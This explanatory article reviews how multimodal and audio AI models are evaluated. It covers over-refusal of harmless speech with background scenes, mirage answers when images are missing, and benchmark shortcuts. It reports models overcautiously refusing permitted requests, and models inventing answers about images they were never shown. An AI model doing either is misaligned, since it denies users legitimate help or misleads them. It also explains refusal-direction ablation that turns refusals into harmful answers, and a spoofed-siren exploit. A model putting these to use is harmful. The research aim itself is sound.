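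The synthetic voices are probably a minor issue. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaced synthetic speech with human recordings in a related test, and average scores on its safety and privacy tasks changed by at most 3.2 percentage points. But that test used real recordings for its background scenes, whereas AOR-Bench used scenes made by a video generator. A clean studio voice laid over sirens may also sound like a narrator rather than a person at the scene. A voice added afterwards may lack acoustic clues to the setting, such as reverberation that suggests a large hall, an example given in *From Sounds to Scenes* (2026).

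DeepSeek-V3, which classified the replies, was instructed to count statements of inability such as "I don't have access" as refusals. Some of the over-refusals may therefore be replies in which the model being tested mistakenly abstained or denied that it could hear at all. Using four other models as judges changed MiMo-Audio's over-refusal rate by at most 1.4 points, but they presumably applied the same broad definition.

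### Did the models hear the scene?

Adding a written description of the background to each clip lowered every model's average over-refusal rate. The researchers conclude that over-refusal mainly comes from failing to interpret the background and to use it in judging safety. These are separate faults, because a model may fail to recognise the sirens, or it may recognise them and still judge the clip only by its words.

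The quality checks favour the second explanation. GPT-Audio was given each background sound and asked whether the written description matched. It confirmed 98% of the descriptions but refused 42.8% of the clips. Since it rejected only 2% of the descriptions, it must have refused at least 40.8% of all clips despite confirming their descriptions. MiMo-V2-Omni confirmed all the descriptions and refused 45.4% of the clips.

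This is not proof, because confirming a description is much easier than recognising a scene. The prompt specified "a forgiving standard" and supplied the correct description every time, so a model that always agreed would have scored 100%. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o-Audio, a different OpenAI model, was right 95.4% of the time on ordinary questions about whether a recording contained a sound, but only 39.8% when the question named a random sound. GPT-Audio may have a similar tendency to agree.

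*VoxSafeBench* separates the two faults more carefully by testing the reverse situation, in which the words are harmless but the voice or background makes an ordinary answer risky, as when a child asks how to use a power drill. It asks the models directly about the audio clue, then checks whether their replies to the request take it into account. It also repeats the request with the clue in writing.

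Qwen3-Omni recognised a child's voice 90.0% of the time but took it into account in only 0.5% of its replies. Gemini 3 Pro recognised it 83.1% of the time and took it into account in 39.5% of its replies, or 85.0% when the prompt stated that the speaker was a child. The low rates occurred even though all the models had received a reminder that voices and background sounds might matter.

Background scenes were an exception. When asked directly about unsafe background sounds, no model recognised more than 55.5% of them, while people recognised 97.5%. Those sounds included sexual noises, which developers may have kept out of training data, so models might do better with the sounds of farms and kitchens. Still, the result makes it plausible that some models in AOR-Bench did not recognise the scene at all.

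The written description could also reduce refusals without showing whether the models hear the background sound. It can include facts that a listener would have to infer from the sounds, such as that the people shouting are firefighters, and the models would give those facts extra weight because of text dominance. Pairing the clip with a description of a different harmless scene would test this. If refusals fell just as much, the models would be responding to the reassuring text and not combining it with the sound.

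A method from *SAKURA* (2025), a test of reasoning about sounds, could help settle the question. *SAKURA* kept only the recordings whose contents a model had identified correctly, and most models still reasoned much worse from the sound than from a written caption. For AOR-Bench, one could ask each model to describe the background in its own words, keep the clips it described correctly, and count refusals among those.

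### Asking the model to consider the scene first

In one remedy that needs no training, Yang and colleagues prompted three models to describe the background sound, identify the spoken request, infer the request's most plausible purpose from both, and only then reply.

| Model | ORR without the prompt | ORR with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.2% | 5.2% |
| GPT-Audio | 43.0% | 18.0% |
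| MiMo-V2-Omni | 43.2% | 20.6% |

Gemini 3 Flash's starting rate is well below its 43.8% in the main test, and the paper does not explain why. The unrounded rate, 31.17%, is not a whole number of clips out of 500, so this comparison probably used a different set of clips.

The prompt contains no information about any particular clip, so if refusals fell because the models used the background, they must already have been able to hear it. That would be better evidence than GPT-Audio's agreement with the descriptions. But the prompt also instructs the models to consider whether the setting makes the request clearly harmless, and it lists "professional, educational, emergency-response, or entertainment" as possibilities. Many of the benchmark's scenes fit these categories, so a model could refuse less often without hearing much of the background.

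The specific instruction to consider the setting is a more likely cause of the improvement than reasoning by itself. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compared four text models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, with reasoning on and off. The share of requests they did not comply with changed by at most 1.5 percentage points.

The researchers do not report how the prompt affected correct refusals, and the MB-Score could hide a drop in them. At an over-refusal rate of 5.2%, Gemini 3 Flash would keep its original MB-Score of 55.9 even if its correct refusals had fallen from 55.6% to 39.6%. Harmful speech with no background sound is a particular concern, because the prompt asks the model to describe a setting that isn't there. The model might invent a harmless one, much as models in mirage tests invent a picture.

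Trusting background sound also creates a security risk, since a thief can play a recording of a siren. AOR-Bench has no clips in which the background sounds innocent but the request is still dangerous, such as someone asking how to build a bomb over kitchen noises, so a model that became less cautious whenever it heard any background sound would score very well. Before using such a prompt, a developer should test it on clips like these and on the speech-only versions.

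### System prompts and steering

General safety instructions made over-refusal worse. The researchers tried system prompts that stressed helpfulness, careful understanding of the request, or strict ethical guidelines. The ethical guidelines generally produced the most refusals, up to 100%. The instruction to understand the request carefully raised refusals in some models and lowered them in others, perhaps because it didn't mention background sound. *SARSteer*, which proposes a way to make audio models safer, also reports that prompt-based defences lead models to refuse harmless speech.

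Yang and colleagues also tried activation steering on MiMo-Audio, Qwen2-Audio and Step-Audio-2-mini. Like Suresh and colleagues, they computed a direction from refused and answered inputs, but subtracted it to make refusals rarer. This reduced over-refusal somewhat, but correct refusals also fell and the MB-Scores got worse. The method makes the same change to every clip, whatever its background contains, so it gives the model no new way to tell a rescue from a theft.

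### Where refusal happens inside the model

An audio-language model could refuse because of something in its audio encoder, its language model or the projector that connects the two. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (September 2026), Foo and Lee tested which of these parts refusals depend on. They used 588 harmful requests from text safety benchmarks, read aloud by a synthetic voice, and paired each with a harmless request on the same subject. For example, they paired a request to write malware with a question about how to contain it.

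At each place in the network, they subtracted the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction r. They then removed whatever part of the activations x lay along it,

x′ = x − (x · r)r,

and rescaled the result to its original size. To see the effect, they compared the model's scores z for first words that typically begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", with those for words that begin an answer, such as "Sure":

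G = log Σ exp(z for refusal words) − log Σ exp(z for answer words)

In Qwen2.5-Omni, G averaged 6.85 for harmful requests, a value at which the refusal words are about 940 times as likely as the answer words. The table shows how much G changed when the researchers removed the direction at one place and tested requests involving types of harm they had not used to find it.

| Place in Qwen2.5-Omni | Change in G |
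|---|---|
| Projector | −0.013 |
| Language model, layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |

Removing the direction at layer 16 brought G down to −0.25, slightly in favour of answering, but removing it at the projector had almost no effect. The other four models also showed their largest effects in the middle or later layers of the language model. Foo and Lee could also separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly at layer 8, although removing the direction there did very little. A probe that detects harmfulness in a layer therefore doesn't show that refusals depend on that layer.

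The size of the effect is less certain than its location. The harmful requests were phrased naturally while the harmless ones followed templates, so the direction partly reflects the difference in wording. With naturally worded harmless requests, the effect at layer 16 shrank to −1.79, which is still much larger than at layer 8. Changing the first word also does not always change the answer. Removing the direction turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but only 10% of Ultravox's and none of DeSTA2.5's.

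In Qwen2.5-Omni, the part that produces a refusal seems to respond to spoken and written requests in much the same way. Foo and Lee computed the direction again from written requests. At layer 16, removing this version while the model processed speech had 99% of the effect of removing the original. This similarity may not hold for every model or method, since *SARSteer* reports that steering methods designed for text models fail with audio input.

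This could explain the results of AOR-Bench, since a language model that learned to refuse from text has had little training on how a siren can change a question's meaning. But the clips that Foo and Lee used had no background scenes. The next step would be to measure how far the activations at layer 16 lie along the refusal direction for the car window question, with and without the sirens. If a model can describe the rescue correctly but this value stays the same, the model recognizes the scene without using it to judge the request.

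## How multimodal assistants are tested and what the scores miss

Most tests of multimodal assistants are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. A typical item has a picture, a question about it and four or five possible answers, one of which is correct. The tester sends the item to the model, usually with an instruction to end its response with a single letter, and software compares that letter with the answer key. The model's accuracy is the share of items it gets right.

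A multiple-choice score doesn't show whether the model needed the picture to answer. Random guessing alone scores 25% on four-option questions, and *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two better ways to answer without looking. One is to use general knowledge, since a model that knows the usual height of refrigerators can answer "How tall is the refrigerator?" without seeing the kitchen. The other is to use patterns in the test's answers. In VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding from video, more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench, books are the right answer to 60 of the 64 questions that involve books and ask which object is closer.

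Testers usually check whether a model needs the picture by removing it and asking the question again. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which presents a Polish benchmark, also runs a test that keeps the picture and options but removes the question, because models can sometimes pick the right option from the list alone.

Such checks find only the shortcuts a model already has, so Brown and colleagues also looked for shortcuts a model could learn. They trained a small text-only model on four fifths of a benchmark's questions, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every question. Training raised the model's score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench. It hardly helped on the exam-style benchmark MMMU, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of that benchmark's multiple-choice questions correctly without the pictures. GPT-4o's shortcut there is mostly knowledge from its original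 training, which may include the test questions.

### The mirage score

Asadi and colleagues ran the missing-picture check on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and two generations of Gemini Pro (2.5 and 3), using three medical and three general benchmarks. They kept the usual prompts, which told the models to answer from the image. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy. The figure for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99% and was highest for the medical ones. They call this share the mirage score:

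mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

A model that scores 60% without images and 80% with them has a mirage score of 60/80 = 75%. But on four-option questions, 25 points of each figure could come from guessing. Subtracting them gives

(60 − 25) / (80 − 25) = 35/55 ≈ 64%

The correction matters more when questions have fewer options. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 960 two-option questions, with and without the pictures. The table compares one of those results with the example above and with three results calculated from Asadi and colleagues' published counts for MMMU-Pro.

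| Model and test | Options | Without images | With images | Mirage score | After subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 4 | 60.0% | 80.0% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MMMU-Pro | 4 | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| GPT-5.1, MMMU-Pro | 4 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MMMU-Pro | 4 | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |
| GPT-6 Luna, HumanVQA | 2 | 54.3% | 88.4% | 61% | 11% |

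Without the images, GPT-6 Luna did little better than random guessing on HumanVQA, although its uncorrected score suggests that it could answer most of the questions.

The published counts also conflict with one of the paper's claims. Asadi and colleagues write that for every model on every benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. But by the counts, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images on MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark. It scored 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points. Either the counts come from a different run or the claim is too strong. The general finding that these models can answer many questions without the images still holds.

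Even a corrected mirage score compares totals rather than individual questions. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right with pictures and 60 right without, between 40 and 60 questions could be in both groups. The model may also have used the picture for a question it could have answered without it. So although a high mirage score is good evidence that a benchmark is a weak test of vision, it doesn't reliably show that a model ignores pictures.

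Some newer models decline to answer when the picture is missing, which makes their scores harder to interpret. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, tested 28 models on 1,116 laboratory science questions, after trying to remove or revise any that could be answered from the text alone. Gemini 4 Argon scored 54.9% with images and 31.4% without, while GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7% and 19.9%. Without images, GPT-6 Astra declined 48.0% of the questions because the image was missing and Gemini 4 Argon declined 0.8%, and the test counts declining as a wrong answer. GPT-6 Astra's lower mirage score (37%, against 57% for Gemini 4 Argon), which is its accuracy without images as a share of its accuracy with them, may therefore not mean that it depends more on the pictures. It got about 38% of the remaining questions right, so it may be just as good at guessing but guess less often.

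A benchmark can be made hard to answer without pictures. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models scored 34 to 61 percentage points lower on the benchmark's basic questions without the image.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues also trained a model to exploit a benchmark's regularities. They took a text-only version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters and trained it on 100,000 examples, with every image removed, from ReXVQA, a collection of about 696,000 four-option questions on chest X-rays. On a test set that the benchmark's creators keep private, the model scored higher than all the leading multimodal models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

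The model was never given an X-ray. It had learned which answers tend to go with which questions and options, and the radiologists had no such practice. The comparison therefore doesn't measure who reads X-rays better, but it does show that a high score on ReXVQA doesn't prove a model can read them. Asking for explanations would not have exposed the problem, because the model wrote some that the researchers could not distinguish from the reference explanations. The multimodal models may still have used the X-rays and scored lower because they had learned less about the test's patterns.

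Human scores also depend on how researchers collect them. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 benchmark reports and found that 52 had no human score. They also tested 153 people. On the two-option questions, the online participants got 66.9% right when they glimpsed each picture for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Thirteen of the 20 models beat the first score, but only six beat the second. On V*, a test of fine detail, the published human accuracy is 98.95%, but these participants reached at most 60.6%, perhaps because they could not enlarge the pictures.

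### How B-Clean works and what it may wrongly remove

Asadi and colleagues propose a way to repair existing benchmarks, called B-Clean:

1. Give every model in the comparison all the questions without pictures.
2. Remove each question that at least one model answers correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the removed questions and any training set the benchmark has, then remove what it can answer too.
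4. Compare the original models, with pictures, on the questions that remain.

They applied it to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro without the optional step. It kept 428 of 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro, 514 of 2,000 in the medical test MedXpertQA-MM and 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA. Nobody has to work out why a question is answerable, because the method removes questions that leaked into training data as well as those that can be guessed from common knowledge or badly written wrong options.

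It also removes questions that a model guessed by luck. If three models guess independently on a four-option question, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − 0.75³ ≈ 58%

So B-Clean could discard more than half of a perfect benchmark, in which every question needs its picture. With ten models, it would discard 94%. Real models often make the same guess, which reduces the loss, but lucky guesses probably account for a good part of the 74–77% that B-Clean removed.

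The remaining questions are also a biased sample, because they are the ones every model got wrong from the text alone. A model that ignored the pictures and repeated its text-only answers would score zero. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. This suggests that many of its answers still followed the text, although the cleaned set may also contain a larger share of very hard questions and mistakes in the answer key.

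Small changes in ranking after a benchmark is cleaned mean little. On the cleaned MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 fell behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, scoring 67.1% to Gemini's 68.2%, a difference of about five questions.

The same difficulty affects tests of sound. *Boosting Omni-Modal Language Models* (2026) checked whether questions about videos need the soundtrack. On one benchmark, Daily-Omni, a vision-language model scored 54.6% without sound, while Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 51.5% with it. The researchers then removed every question that the vision-language model answered correctly at least once in 16 tries. Random guessing alone would remove 99% of four-option questions this way. When theLLM was retested without sound on the remaining questions, it scored only 1.8–4.2% on five of the seven filtered benchmarks. A score so far below chance suggests that the filter mostly kept questions this model reliably gets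 wrong.

A gentler version of either method would ask each text-only question several times with the options in a different order, and remove it only if the model answers correctly more often than expected by chance. As another safeguard, Brown and colleagues compare their filter with random removal. Their hand-written rules removed 54% of VSI-Bench. For a model trained on similar questions, this widened the gap between scores with and without the video from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4.

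### The photographs that people take

A test question may be unrealistic even if answering it requires the image. Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen says in *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026) that the usual test images come from sighted people and show an obvious subject. They rarely resemble a blurred phone photo that shows only half a label.

That article is based on *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, by Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025), who surveyed 106 people with varying degrees of visual impairment and used the answers to choose five tasks for testing 12 open models. Most of the pictures and videos came from blind and low-vision people. The table shows the lowest and highest scores for four of the tasks, each in an easier and a harder form.

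| Task | Easier form | Harder form |
|---|---|---|
| Describe a photo (similarity score out of 100) | General descriptions: 70.9–81.0 | Culturally specific content: 47.4–76.9 |
| Answer a question about a photo | In English: 40.2–75.6% | In 34 other languages: 16.9–44.9% |
| Name an object in a video | Everyday objects: 52.2–69.8% | Assistive devices: 20.8–44.2% |
| Answer a question about a video | Colour, shape or number: 56.0–78.2% | Items that are not in the video: 7.7–17.7% |

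In the fifth task, seven of the eight models tested could hardly read Braille at all.

The last row of the table is the most worrying for users. When asked what was written on a parcel that wasn't in the video, the models usually gave an answer when they should have replied that the video did not contain enough information. Telling them to express uncertainty improved some models only modestly and made others decline questions they could have answered.

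The second row shows how training on similar material can inflate a score. PaliGemma scored highest in English (75.6%) and lowest in other languages (16.9%). Its training data included questions from the same collection, and it often replied in English even when the question was in another language.

These were small models from 2024 and early 2025, and the study did not compare good photos with bad ones. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison with 1,859 photos of household products taken by blind and low-vision people. GPT-4.1, the best of the four models tested, identified 98% of the products in photos without quality problems, 75% when a photo was blurred, badly framed, rotated or otherwise flawed, and 69% when it had several flaws. Blind and low-vision people took the good photos too, so the gap comes from the flaws and perhaps from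 the kinds of product that are hard to photograph, such as cans with curved labels.

A realistic test also needs photos that nobody could read. Garg and colleagues cite research by Davis and colleagues in which only 46% of 265 photos of medicine packaging were legible. For the others, the right answer to a question about the dose is that the photo doesn't show it clearly. A benchmark that treats every original photo as sufficient would penalise this reply. When Ahmed and colleagues gradually blurred the correct pictures, the share of questions that one version of their trained model declined rose from 22.2% to 74.8%, and many of those extra abstentions may have been justified.

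### Grading refusals and invented answers

Software can check a multiple-choice answer against a key, but deciding whether a reply is a refusal, an abstention or a mirage requires interpretation. The simplest method is to search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I can't", count any reply that contains one as a refusal, and count the rest as answers. The hypothetical replies below, to a question about the dose of a medicine, show how this method can misclassify replies.

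| Reply | Verdict from the phrase list | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry he's ill. The label says 10 ml." | Refusal | A full answer |
| "A pharmacist would be the best person to ask." | Answer | An evasion |
| "I can't read the dose because the photo is blurred." | Refusal | A justified abstention |
| "I can't see the dose, but it's usually 10 ml." | Refusal | A guess |

Some of the models that Suresh and colleagues trained often gave replies like the last one.

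Many researchers therefore have another model judge the replies. This works well when the judge only has to compare a final answer with a key. Han and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 separately grade the same 1,111 replies, and the two models disagreed on one. The task leaves little room for error, though two models can agree and both be wrong.

Judging behaviour is harder. Ahmed and colleagues compared two automatic judges with human labels for 420 replies, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

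κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A judge that received the reply and a caption of the picture scored 0.63, and one that received only the reply scored 0.47. Both found about 96% of the mirages, but only 60% of the replies the first judge flagged were real mirages, and only 48% of those the second flagged.

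The second judge counts any reply without a hint of doubt as a mirage, even if the description is accurate. If the tester swaps an X-ray for a photo of a dog and the model replies that it sees a dog, the reply still counts as a mirage. For the same replies from the ten original models, the second judge reported mirage rates of 70.0–97.9%, while the first reported 45.0–88.2%. Mirage rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if the judges worked in the same way. A judge can also correctly apply a questionable rule. The strategy scores in AQUA, for example, penalised natural answers for not naming the object first.

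Even when every reply is graded correctly, combining the grades into one score can mislead. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 30.6% on the laboratory questions of Han and colleagues, compared with 54.9% for Gemini 4 Argon. But 500 of its 774 errors were empty refusals, which the researchers link to safety filters. It got 342 of the 616 questions it answered right, or 55.5%. Those questions may have been easier than average, so this doesn't prove that the two models are equally good at science. But the 30.6% score understates how often Claude Opus 5.5 is right when it answers. The low score is still realistic for a chemist whose questions the filters block.

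A refusal rate that combines harmful and harmless requests has the same defect, and so does a mirage rate reported without the false abstention rate.

### One request in seven versions

A single reply cannot show whether the model used the picture, so a better test keeps the request the same and changes one other thing at a time.

Suppose the parent photographs a single bottle and types, "How much of this fever syrup should my seven-year-old have?" The label gives 10 ml for ages 6 to 8 and 15 ml for ages 9 to 11. These doses are for illustration only. The tester should choose 10 ml because a model would probably give that answer without reading the label, and should put different numbers on the other labels so that the number in a reply is a clue to its source.

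| Version | What the model receives | Right response | What a failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct image | The photo and the typed question | 10 ml | "15 ml": it read the wrong line. Only "ask a pharmacist": over-refusal or needless abstention |
| No image | The question alone | No photo has arrived; please send it | Any dose is a mirage. "10 ml" also casts doubt on the correct answer in the first version |
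| Blank image | A white rectangle and the question | The picture is blank; please take another | A dose: it did not check the content. A safety refusal: the blank picture may have lowered the refusal threshold |
| Wrong image | The same brand's allergy syrup, labelled 2.5 ml | This is allergy syrup, not fever syrup | "2.5 ml": it read the label but missed the mismatch. "10 ml": it followed its expectation |
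| Altered image | The first photo with 10 ml edited to 12 ml | The label says 12 ml | "10 ml": it followed its expectation, or the digits were lost before they reached the language model |
| Spoken version | The first photo and the question read aloud | 10 ml | "15 ml": it probably heard "eleven". A request for the age: it missed the word altogether |
| Ambiguous version | A photo of two strengths of the syrup, labelled 10 ml and 5 ml | Both doses, each with its bottle, or a question about which bottle | One dose with no bottle named: it did not settle what "this" meant |

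In the altered version, a good assistant might add that 12 ml is an unusual dose and suggest checking with a pharmacist. That answer should count as correct as long as it also reports what the label says.

The versions are most useful together. A model that answers 10 ml for the correct photo, for no photo and for the altered label is probably not using the label at all, though an ordinary benchmark would count the first answer as correct. If a model answers 12 ml for the altered label but invents a dose when the photo is missing, it can read the label but needs training on when to decline. A model that fails only the spoken version needs better speech recognition.

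Replies vary, so the tester should run each version several times. Estimating a failure rate also requires many different requests. With 200, a failure rate of 10% would be accurate to within about 4 percentage points, and running the seven versions of each request five times would produce 7,000 replies. Software can check most of the numbers, but people should grade at least a sample of the abstentions and clarifying questions.

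Results should be reported separately for each version. An assistant that always reads out a dose could pass the correct, altered and spoken versions. One that always asks for a better photo could, under lenient grading, pass the three versions with a missing, blank or wrong picture. Both would score three out of seven, although the first could state the wrong dose for a child and the second would never state a dose at all.
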